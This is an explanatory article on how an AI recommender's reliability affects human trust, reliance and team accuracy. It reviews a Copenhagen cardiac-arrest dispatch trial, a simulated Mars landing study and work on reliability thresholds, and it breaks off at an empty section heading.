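# How an AI Recommender's Reliability Affects Human Trust and Team Performance in High-Stakes Decisions

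## What do reliability, trust and calibration mean in this research?

An AI recommender proposes a judgement or an action to a person, who makes the final decision. Doctors consult such systems about diagnoses, and judges consult them about bail. More than 55 percent of human resource leaders in the United States use predictive algorithms in hiring, according to studies cited in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023). The decision is usually left to a person so that they can overrule the system when it is wrong. Whether people manage this depends partly on how often the system is right. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this dependence long before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work on autopilots and alarms.

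A trial in Copenhagen is an example of this arrangement. People who call the city's emergency number reach a dispatcher, usually a nurse, who has to judge from the caller's words whether someone's heart has stopped. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a machine learning model that analysed calls as they happened. The model updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a preset threshold, the software showed the dispatcher a warning in a randomly chosen half of cases and withheld it in the other half. Dispatchers were free to ignore the warning. They couldn't see the patient and had little time to think, and those who recognised an arrest took about 1.7 minutes on average.

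Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1 percent) with warnings on screen and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without them, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. If dispatchers in the group with warnings had followed every one, they would have recognised the remaining 22 arrests. They would also have treated many other calls as arrests, because 2,122 of the 2,581 warnings in that group were false.

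### Reliability

Reliability is the share of a recommender's recommendations that are correct over a stated set of cases. A reliability figure means little without that set. The Copenhagen model processed 169,049 calls. It flagged 85.0 percent of the cardiac arrests and raised no alarm on 97.4 percent of the other calls, so it was right on about 97 percent of all calls. When it did raise an alarm, it was right 17.8 percent of the time. Cardiac arrests are so rare that a model that never raised an alarm would have been right on more than 99 percent of calls. Researchers therefore often report the share of alarms that are correct (positive predictive value) separately from the share of cases without an alarm that needed none (negative predictive value).

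Reliability also differs from predictability. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, had thirty people play a missile-defence game with automated aiming assistants that hit roughly 70 percent or roughly 30 percent of targets without a human player. At equal hit rates, players trusted and relied more on assistants that always missed in the same direction than on those that missed at random. An aiming assistant is quite different from a system that proposes a diagnosis, but the experiment suggests that people may trust and rely on two equally reliable recommenders to different degrees.

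### Trust is an attitude, following is a behaviour

Most later work borrows its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust differs from following, which means deciding as the recommender proposes, whatever the person thinks of it. Many papers call this behaviour "reliance".

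Lee and See treat trust as an attitude towards a system. Beliefs about the system shape that attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an aid and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A person may also follow a recommendation they doubt because they have no time to check it. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following a recommendation, and experiments also find that the two don't always occur together.

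Two older terms describe recurring errors in how people follow automation. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits the machines could have provided. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms. This is consistent with the Copenhagen trial, where dispatchers saw more than four false warnings for every true one, although the trial did not test why they passed over the 22 arrests.

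In a single decision, overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe outcomes, while "automation bias" and "complacency" are proposed causes of overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* identifies it by users' deference to the system even when contrary evidence is available. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. An instance of overreliance doesn't prove either cause, because a person can check a wrong recommendation carefully and still accept it when the evidence itself is misleading.

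### Two senses of calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the recommender can do. It can match on average or case by case, and a person whose trust is right on average can still trust the recommender far too much or too little in individual cases.

Suppose a recommender is right on 80 of 100 two-option decisions. The person using it knows this figure exactly and accepts 80 percent of its recommendations, but cannot tell which ones are right, so chooses at random. On average, this person accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80. Someone who accepted the 80 right recommendations and rejected the 20 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate and get all 100 decisions right.

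The random accepter has zero discrimination, which is the difference between how often a person follows right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. Lee and See separated similar ideas. They reserved "calibration" for the overall correspondence between trust and capability, and used "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Good discrimination does not guarantee a good overall level of trust. Someone who rejects all 20 wrong recommendations but also 24 of the 80 right ones makes 76 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting every recommendation.

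*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much performance people lose by following recommendations too often or too seldom, and how much they lose by following them in the wrong cases. It looks at cases where the person's own answer differs from the recommendation, and compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. Reliance loss is how much worse the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow recommendations at the person's overall rate but could still choose the best cases in which to follow them. Discrimination loss is how much worse the person does than this constrained decision-maker. The paper expresses both losses as fractions of the ideal decision-maker's gain over the better of two simple policies, always following and never following.

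Suppose a person and the recommender disagree on ten cases. Based on the details of each case, the recommender has a 90 percent chance of being right in six of them and a 30 percent chance in the other four.

- The ideal decision-maker follows in the six and refuses in the four, for an expected 8.2 correct decisions.
- Always following yields 6.6, and never following yields 3.4, so the most that good judgement can add is 1.6.
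- A perfect chooser who has to follow eight times gets 7.4, a reliance loss of 0.8, or half of the available gain.
- A real person who follows eight times at random gets about 5.96. The further 1.44 is discrimination loss, 90 percent of the available gain.

This person follows the recommender too often, but most of the harm comes from following the wrong recommendations. Telling them the recommender's overall accuracy might correct how often they follow it without improving their choice of which recommendations to follow.

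Guo and colleagues also object to judging overreliance by outcomes. Their ideal decision-maker would still follow some wrong recommendations, about 0.6 of the six in this example, and an outcome count would record those as overreliance even though following them was the best choice available. Outcome counts also treat a close decision the same as one where the evidence strongly favors one option. They can also produce an apparent contradiction, in which a team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to follow the AI too little, yet makes most of its mistakes by accepting wrong advice. Both can be true if the team has trouble telling right advice from wrong. The objection is a good one, but outcome counts remain common practice, and they are far easier to collect because they don't require a model of what an ideal person would have believed.

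### Team accuracy

Team accuracy is the share of the person's final decisions that are correct when the recommender helps. For decisions with two options, it can be calculated from the recommender's reliability (r), the rate at which the person follows right recommendations (A), and the rate at which the person follows wrong ones (W).

**team accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × (1 − W)**

A final decision is correct only when the person follows a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Schoeffer and colleagues base their analysis on the sum of these two cases, which they call correct adherence and correct overrides.

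Let r = 0.80, A = 0.90 and W = 0.50. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are right, and the person follows 72 of them. The other 20 are wrong, and the person rejects 10. Team accuracy is therefore 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the recommender alone. If the person's unaided accuracy, the share they get right without the recommender, is 0.75, the team does better than either alone. Its lead over the recommender is only two points because the person corrects ten wrong recommendations but rejects eight right ones. The overall rate of following is also 0.82, but it equals team accuracy only because W is one half.

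The identity applies only to choices between two options, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one among many. The identity also weighs all errors equally, so a missed cardiac arrest counts the same as an ambulance sent needlessly. Finally, A and W may change when r changes. People may follow a more reliable recommender more often, even when it is wrong, which would cancel part of the gain.

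### How researchers measure trust and following

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which can show how much someone trusts a system but not whether that trust is deserved. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice, including whether they thought their trust matched its performance. Those who trusted their system more also tended to see a closer match. Rehman warns that this belief may differ from actual calibration, which can't be checked without independent data on how each system performed. The survey had no such data.

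The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. Agreement is easy to record, but it is a poor guide to how well people judge when to follow a recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the recommender is right on seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations can get 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the decisions right, depending on which seven they follow. Agreement also doesn't show that the recommendation influenced the decision. In the Copenhagen study, dispatchers in the control group never saw the warnings, but their decisions still matched 90.5 percent of the true ones.

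To measure how advice changes people's answers, many experiments ask participants for an answer, then show them the AI's recommendation and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only initial disagreements are informative, because a person who already agrees with the AI has nothing to switch. When the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the person can switch to a correct answer, switch to a wrong one, keep a correct answer or keep a wrong one.

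Extending the worked example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the person's first answers are right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the recommender is right, and the person never abandons an answer that the recommender shares. The two then disagree in 35 of 100 cases. The recommender is right in 20 of them, and the person switches in 12 of those 20. The recommender is wrong in the other 15, and the person switches in 5 of those 15.

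| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the recommendation | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Team accuracy | Correct final decisions | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Switch rate | Disagreements that end in a switch to the recommendation | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches when the recommendation is right and the first answer wrong | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch when the recommendation is wrong and the first answer right | 10 of 15 (67%) |
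| Overreliance, out of all wrong recommendations (W) | Wrong recommendations that match the final decision | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Overreliance, out of disagreements with a wrong recommendation | Switches to a wrong answer | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Overreliance, out of all disagreements | Switches to a wrong answer | 5 of 35 (14%) |

The last three rows give three overreliance rates for the same person's behaviour, and researchers use all three. Half of the ten wrong recommendations counted in the 50 percent figure match mistakes the person had already made before seeing any advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides by the disagreements in which the AI is wrong, which gives 33 percent. The formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of reliance measures by Raees and Papangelis (2026), divides by all disagreements and gives 14 percent. Comparing overreliance rates across papers without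 checking the denominator is therefore risky.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, but the reviewers argue that neither measure can show whether people followed the right recommendations. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement in the wider literature is probably weaker than these counts suggest.

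Twenty of the 22 asked participants for an initial answer before showing them the advice. This isolates the effect of the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no such step and that people may anchor on their first answer. The Copenhagen trial avoided the initial answer by hiding the warnings at random, which required a live emergency service and sixteen months of calls. Most of the reviewed experiments were much less realistic. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Their results apply most directly to people with no special training and little to lose from a wrong answer.

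## What differs between an adviser that is always right and one that is right 60 percent of the time?

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested an adviser at two levels of reliability in a simulated Mars landing. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, received a recommendation from an "AI Mission Computer" and made the final decision on whether a probe should attempt to land. The computer was right in every trial for 90 people (phase 1) and in 60 percent of trials for another 90 (phase 2). As in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its answers in advance, so they could choose how often it erred and on which trials.

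In phase 2, the computer gave wrong advice under one specific weather condition rather than at random, and participants did not know this. The researchers wanted to imitate algorithms that do well on cases like their training data and fail on noisy or unfamiliar ones. According to earlier research, poor automation begins to affect people at roughly 70 percent reliability, so the researchers chose a lower figure, 60 percent.

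### One trial, step by step

A full trial had five steps.

1. **Conditions.** The participant looked at three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe or risky, and then saw the computer's judgement on the same question, which was correct in both phases.
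2. **Trajectory.** The computer proposed a flight path. Six charts described it: speed against altitude, heating rate, total heat load, acceleration, position over the ground and confidence in the landing. Shading marked the safe, risky and dangerous ranges.
3. **First decision.** The participant chose to execute the landing or abort it.
4. **Advice.** The computer revealed whether it would execute or abort.
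5. **Final decision.** The participant kept or changed their answer.

Srivastava and Feigh (2022), in slides titled *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, describe varying how much participants knew before they saw the advice. A third skipped the first step and started with the charts, which imitates a "black box" recommender that gives advice without background. Another third looked at the screens, and the rest also answered a multiple-choice question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Within each third, half the participants only looked at the charts and half also marked each chart as good, bad or maybe. This 3 × 2 design produced six groups of 15 people in phase 1.

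Participants needed no knowledge of spaceflight. They watched instructional videos and completed six practice rounds, and those who met a set standard went on to ten real trials with no time limit. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), who reused phase 2 data in a follow-up experiment, report in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* that participants were told during practice, but not during the real trials, whether their decisions were right. Phase 2 participants could therefore suspect a mistake in the real trials only by comparing the advice with the charts and conditions.

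### Shared situation awareness

The researchers expected people to judge advice better if they had seen the information behind it. They call the goal shared situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts a definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Team members share it to the extent that they have the same awareness of what they all need to know. In the Mars task, for example, the commander and the computer should both have information about a dust storm near the landing site.

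Srivastava and colleagues measured shared awareness by how often participants gave the same answer as the computer before seeing its answer. They call this a crude measure, and it is especially hard to interpret in phase 2, where matching the computer sometimes means making the same mistake. They treat 60 percent agreement as the ideal in that phase, but a person can also reach that rate by matching some of the computer's wrong answers and missing some of its right ones.

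The National Academies note that researchers have well-developed objective measures of situation awareness. Srivastava and colleagues relied on agreement instead, and acknowledge that they could not directly verify that shared awareness increased. They infer the increase from better performance, reasoning that high-performing teams share an understanding of their task. This inference is weak because a person who can see a dust storm may make a better decision simply by knowing about the storm, regardless of what information the computer has.

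### When the computer was always right

The computer was always right in phase 1, so participants' first decisions were correct whenever they matched its advice on the landing, which they had not yet seen. Participants who had not seen the conditions were right 60 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 95 percent for those who had. The effect of context was statistically significant (F(2,82) = 10.425, p = 0.0001). The F statistic compares differences between groups with differences among people in the same group, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if context made no difference.

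After participants saw the advice, final agreement averaged about 90 percent at every level of context, with no significant difference between levels (p = 0.9265). People who had not seen the conditions closed the earlier gap by changing their answers. With a perfect recommender, the extra information therefore improved people's own judgement but had no detectable effect on the final decision.

The computer alone would have scored 100 percent. Participants overruled it in about one trial in ten, and each time they turned a right answer into a wrong one.

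Participants who had seen the conditions needed less correction from the computer, and they may also have been less willing to accept it. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, participants without this context would have disagreed with the computer on about 27 of 100 first decisions and 10 final ones, switching to its answer in nearly two thirds of disagreements. Participants with context would have disagreed on about 12 first decisions and 10 final ones, switching in only a fifth. These fractions could be well off, because the midpoint of a range need not be its average. But the study's own test also found that context strongly affected how often people changed their answer to match the computer's (F(2,82) = 18.95, p < 0.0001).

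The authors first published phase 1 on its own, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022). There they describe the frequent switching among people without context as over-reliance, although phase 1 had no wrong recommendations to follow, so over-reliance could not occur. In the 2023 preprint, the authors concede that switching may count as positive behaviour when the computer is always right. A habit of giving way to the computer could still be dangerous with a worse recommender, and phase 2 gives some evidence on that.

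### When the computer was right 60 percent of the time

In phase 2, people's first decisions matched the computer's 60 to 75 percent of the time without context and 55 to 70 percent with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.2127). Context also had no significant effect on final agreement (p = 0.0806). However, overall agreement is a poor test of context, because if context works as intended, people will accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones, and the two changes will partly cancel out.

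Srivastava and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong advice separately. As context increased, final agreement with right advice rose towards 100 percent and agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40 percent. Context significantly affected agreement with wrong advice (F(2,82) = 8.115, p = 0.0006), but they report no separate test for right advice. They may have decided to split the data only after the overall test fell short, but a p value this small would remain significant after a strict correction for fifty tests.

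Marking the charts as good or bad had no significant effect on agreement in either phase. It did affect the accuracy of final decisions in the larger follow-up (p = 0.0137), although Srivastava and Feigh write that only the type of information mattered.

As with the Copenhagen control group, participants could agree with the computer without being influenced by it. A participant who got every first decision right in phase 2 would have matched the computer 60 percent of the time. Anyone whose first decisions matched it more often must have made some of the same mistakes before seeing its advice. If someone without context matched 67 percent of all recommendations, including 80 percent of the right ones, they would also have matched nearly half of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that the weather caused the computer's errors and participants without context never saw the weather.

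Some of the remaining agreement with wrong advice may be mistakes that people would have made alone. This complicates the paper's interpretation of that agreement as a bias towards the AI that context can reduce but not eliminate. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, some of the agreement may not be overreliance, since even an ideal decision-maker might have chosen to land after seeing only the charts. Context may have improved decisions by making people better at resisting the computer, or by helping them reach the right answer earlier, so that they had less to resist.

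### What the two phases imply for team accuracy

The team accuracy identity makes the phases easier to compare. In it, r is the computer's reliability, and A and W are the rates at which people follow its right and wrong recommendations. The figures below are illustrative, based on the approximate results and the assumption that people follow 90 percent of right recommendations throughout. For the less reliable computer, the assumed rate of following wrong recommendations is 60 percent without context and 40 percent with context.

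| Situation | r | A | W | Team accuracy | Compared with the computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.90 | none to follow | 0.90 | 10 points worse |
| Right 60 percent of the time, no context | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 | 10 points better |
| Right 60 percent of the time, with context | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78 | 18 points better |

The results are close to the measured ones. In the follow-up, Srivastava and Feigh found that final decisions were right about 70 percent of the time without context or explanations and about 80 percent with either, a significant difference.

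In the illustration, the computer's reliability falls by 40 points between the phases, but team accuracy falls by only 20 points without context and 12 with it. The drop is smaller because people reject some of the wrong advice. Getting better at this helps more when more of the advice is wrong. Cutting W by 20 points adds 8 points to team accuracy when 40 percent of recommendations are wrong. It would add 1 point if 5 percent were wrong, and nothing in phase 1, when every recommendation is right.

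A team that does better than the computer hasn't necessarily benefited from it. If the trials in phase 2 were about as hard as those in phase 1, final accuracies of about 70 and 80 percent are no clear improvement on people's first decisions in phase 1, and may be a decline. The authors report the first decisions of phase 2 only as agreement with the computer, so it is unclear whether a recommender that was right 60 percent of the time helped anyone.

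### Did participants learn when the computer fails?

Besides a fall in agreement with wrong advice, the authors conclude in the preprint that context helped people discern the computer's "error boundary", the circumstances in which it goes wrong. The journal version appeared in *Cognition, Technology & Work* in July 2024 under a new title, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2024). In the abstract, they write that participants could "pinpoint the limitations" of the AI. The abstract contains no figures and no mention of any change to the earlier results.

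Participants could have behaved as reported without knowing when the computer fails. A commander who sees a dust storm over the landing site can abort because of the storm, and would then reject a wrong recommendation to land whether or not they knew that. The preprint's authors recorded decisions and used questionnaires to measure trust and workload, but they do not report asking participants what condition caused the errors. Even with context, participants accepted around two in five wrong recommendations. Better evidence would be a participant who grew more suspicious of the computer in bad weather after seeing it fail there, but the authors report no analysis of how behaviour changed over the ten trials.

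The design also gave people with context an unusual amount of help. Their screens showed the weather, which determined when the computer would fail, and the computer's own judgement of the conditions, which was always correct. The paper describes the computer's errors as "all risky", which suggests that the computer recommended landings it should have advised against. If so, a participant could see the computer rate conditions as risky in the first step and then recommend a landing in the fourth. That contradiction would be a strong warning sign, and the study cannot separate its effect from the effect of seeing the weather.

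The result supports showing people the information that reveals a recommender's errors. Designers can do this without exposing the algorithm's inner workings, which the researchers rightly count as an advantage. But the researchers knew which information to show because they had written the errors themselves. A hospital or a bank may not know which facts distinguish its recommender's good advice from its bad advice. People in phase 2 who saw the conditions also reported more effort and mental demand. In the follow-up, one-sentence explanations of the advice raised accuracy about as much, so they are another option.

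### Did trust change?

After the ten trials, participants rated their trust in the computer's capabilities on a scale from −3 to 3. Context had no significant effect on these ratings in phase 2 (p = 0.4764), and the authors report that it had no influence in phase 1 either. In their discussion, they state that the presence of context does not affect trust. Their data do not support the claim, made in the abstracts of both the preprint and the journal version, that context calibrated people's trust.

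In the slides, Srivastava and Feigh define calibration to mean that more context should raise trust if the AI is reliable. A full test would also check whether context lowers trust in an unreliable AI. That would require comparing the effect of context in the two phases, and they report no such comparison. Trust declined slightly with more context in phase 2, but the trend was not significant. This doesn't prove that trust stayed the same, because with 30 people at each level of context, a comparison between two levels would be likely to detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

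The authors also conclude that the computer's reliability influenced trust. This is plausible, but they analyse trust separately in each phase and report no direct test of the difference between phases. Participants in the follow-up, who all worked with the 60 percent computer, gave mildly positive trust ratings, close to 1, whether or not they had context or explanations. The computer was only ten percentage points better than a coin toss, but without feedback on the landings, participants had little basis for a more accurate rating.

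The trust results still help distinguish trusting the computer from following its recommendations. People with more context accepted fewer wrong recommendations but gave the computer roughly the same trust ratings. The questionnaire alone would not have revealed the experiment's main effect.

### How far the comparison can go

The preprint presents the study as a 3 × 2 × 2 design with reliability as the third factor, but the researchers appear to have run the phases one after the other. In their 2022 paper, Srivastava and colleagues reported the phase 1 results and left a less accurate AI to "future versions of the experiment". They assigned people at random to levels of context within each phase, but apparently not to levels of reliability, so differences between the phases could partly reflect who signed up at different times. The statistical tests in the preprint also cover one phase at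 a time. The comparison between a perfect recommender and a poor one is therefore descriptive.

Testing only two levels of reliability also reveals little about the range between them, where many useful recommenders would fall. The errors followed the weather, so the results may not apply to a recommender that is right 60 percent of the time but fails unpredictably. Context about the weather would be much less useful with such a recommender.

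Each participant in phase 2 saw only about four wrong recommendations. With 30 people at each level of context, the main finding rests on roughly 120 decisions per level. The researchers acknowledge that the task was simple, that they designed the errors to be detectable by novices, and that people worked with the computer only briefly. They also expect that a commander on a real mission would have moderate to expert experience. Such a commander might notice errors that novices miss, or might work with a recommender whose errors are much harder to see.

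The landing was fictional, so no real probe was at stake, and participants, unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, were under no time pressure. Srivastava and Feigh report that people without context or explanations took roughly 3 seconds per trial on average. If that figure is right, these participants can hardly have read six charts, and some of their agreement with wrong advice may reflect haste more than confidence in the computer.

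## How reliable must a recommender be before it improves decisions?

The Mars commanders decided more accurately than a computer that was right 60 percent of the time, but they may have done no better than they would have without it. Whether a recommender improves decisions depends on what the team is compared with. One test compares the team with the unaided person, and a harder one compares it with whichever of the two is more accurate alone. If a person is right 60 percent of the time alone, and 80 percent of the time with a recommender that scores 90 percent alone, the team passes the first test and fails the second. The first test is the relevant one when the law requires a human decision, because the person can't be replaced. If an organisation is free to automate, failing the second test means that keeping the person lowers accuracy.

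### The 70 percent threshold

The best-known estimate is that a recommender must be 70 percent reliable before it improves decisions. It comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon of 35 comparisons from earlier studies. Each comparison was between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. The aids were mostly alarms and detection systems for tasks such as flying, driving and baggage screening.

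In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) count 16 studies in Wickens and Dixon's synthesis and describe how the two reached their 70 percent figure. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability and found significant differences between them. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line that predicted the score from the share of cases the aid got right. Scores rose with reliability, and the line crossed zero at 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77 percent). Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help.

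These scores depend on both sample size and the size of the effect, so a large benefit in a small study can score 0. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which are the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread of people's performance. They dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided comparison and added three others, which gave 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The crossover moved slightly, to 65 percent, but its confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in effects.

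The evidence that poor aids do harm is also thin. Only nine of the 34 comparisons had negative effects, and all nine came from two studies by the same research group, using similar flight simulations. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. In their data, all nine comparisons measured a task that people were doing alongside a more important one. In the 19 comparisons where people had a single task, every effect was positive, including two large ones from an aid that was right 67 percent of the time. In one of the two studies with negative effects, people performed slightly worse with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The other demands on people's attention may therefore matter as much as the aid's reliability.

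### Why the threshold moves

The person's unaided accuracy is one reason to doubt that any single figure could hold everywhere. Suppose someone keeps every answer that the recommender shares and, when the two disagree, follows the recommender in a fixed fraction (p) of cases chosen at random. If the person's unaided accuracy is h and the recommender's reliability is r, then:

**team accuracy = h + p × (r − h)**

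When a person follows a recommender in this way, the team's accuracy always falls between the person's and the recommender's, so the recommender improves decisions only if it is more accurate than the person. A recommender that is right 60 percent of the time helps a novice who is right 55 percent of the time, but one that is right 90 percent of the time makes an expert who is right 95 percent of the time less accurate.

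People benefit from a recommender less accurate than themselves only if they can tell its good advice from its bad advice. Suppose the person is right 75 percent of the time, the recommender is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the recommender is right in 15 and only the person is right in 30. The person's accuracy improves only if they switch to the recommender's answer at more than twice the rate in those 15 cases as in those 30.

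The threshold also depends on whether people can see the evidence for themselves. Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which participants had access to all the raw information, so they could form their own judgements, which a poor aid could make worse. Someone with no evidence can only guess, and even an aid that is right 55 percent of the time is more accurate than a coin toss. The 70 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to systems whose inputs the user cannot see.

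Base rates matter too, because most alarms can be false when hazards are rare, as in the Copenhagen trial. An aid that flags 75 percent of hazards and correctly clears 75 percent of harmless cases is 75 percent reliable at any base rate. Three in four of its alarms are true if hazards make up half of all cases, but only about 3 in 100 are true if hazards make up 1 percent. An operator would have good reason to treat the alarms very differently in the two settings.

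Rein and colleagues wanted to assess software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close, but its measured reliability depended on whether they counted the aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone. It was comfortably above their 65 percent crossover when they counted a large set of those pairs and well below it when they counted none. Most of the pairs would never have concerned a controller, and there was no agreed rule for which ones to count.

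Two aids with the same reliability can also make different kinds of errors. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. In both experiments, a simple on-off alert was right in 60 of 80 encounters. It made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots in the second experiment detected conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on target better, although they responded less readily to the alert's warnings.

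An alarm can help people detect more malfunctions without freeing their attention for other work. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave 65 engineering students three simultaneous simulated flight tasks. Four groups had an alarm for one of the tasks, which signalled 69, 75, 88 or 94 percent of malfunctions, and a fifth group had no alarm. All four alarm groups caught more malfunctions than the group without one, including the 69 percent group, whose alarm fell just below the 70 percent threshold. But that group watched the gauges about as much as people with no alarm did, and it lost an early lead on another task. Whether such an alarm is an improvement depends on the value of the other work.

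### What an ideal team could achieve

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, separates the information someone has from how they use it. An observer has to decide whether a case contains a signal, such as a tumour on a scan, or only noise. The amount of evidence varies randomly from case to case. It tends to be greater in signal cases, but the bell-shaped distributions of evidence for signal and noise cases overlap. The distance between the centres of these distributions, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the observer tells signal from noise. A d′ of 0 is chance performance and a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect.

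Researchers calculate d′ from the hit rate, the share of signals the observer reports, and the false alarm rate, the share of noise cases the observer wrongly reports as signals:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. If signals and noise are equally common and the observer favours neither answer, a d′ of 1.5 gives about 77 percent correct and a d′ of 1.35 gives about 75 percent.

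If a person and an aid have independent evidence and the person weighs both sources ideally, the team's d′ is:

**team d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)**

A person with a d′ of 1.5 working with an aid with a d′ of 1.35 could therefore reach a d′ of about 2.02, or 84 percent correct. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold for useful automation at a d′ of about 1.35. Even an aid at their proposed threshold could add seven percentage points to the person's accuracy.

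The calculations below hold the person's accuracy at 77 percent and vary the aid's accuracy. The last column shows the result if the person settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin.

| Aid alone | Ideal team | Team that tosses a coin when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 64% |
| 60% | 79% | 69% |
| 70% | 82% | 74% |
| 75% | 84% | 76% |
| 90% | 93% | 84% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 88% |

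An aid cannot lower the accuracy of an ideal team, because an ideal decision-maker ignores a useless aid. A weak aid still carries some information, and any harm to accuracy comes from how people use it. A useless aid can still waste time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, one that was right 50 percent of the time, or no aid. Students took longer to reach correct answers with the 50 percent aid, which carried no information, than with no aid.

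The ideal is also hard to reach, partly because it requires the aid to report how strong its evidence is. If the 75 percent aid gives only yes or no, the best possible team accuracy is about 82 percent. To reach that, the person would follow 93 percent of the right recommendations and 49 percent of the wrong ones. As Guo and colleagues argued, following a wrong recommendation is sometimes the best choice available.

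The formula also assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's. If the noise in their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same blurred image, the ideal team's accuracy falls from 84 to about 80 percent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that, for numerical forecasts, the more the two sets of errors overlap, the more accurate the AI and the less accurate the person must be to justify using the AI's forecast.

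*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes people's misuse of advice in its model. When the person and the AI have largely the same information, a weak AI makes decisions worse because the harm from misuse outweighs the little the AI adds. A very strong AI does better without the person. The team outperforms both members only when the AI falls between these extremes, and this range narrows as their information overlaps more. In this model, the reliability threshold therefore depends on the overlap.

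### How people combine their judgement with an aid's

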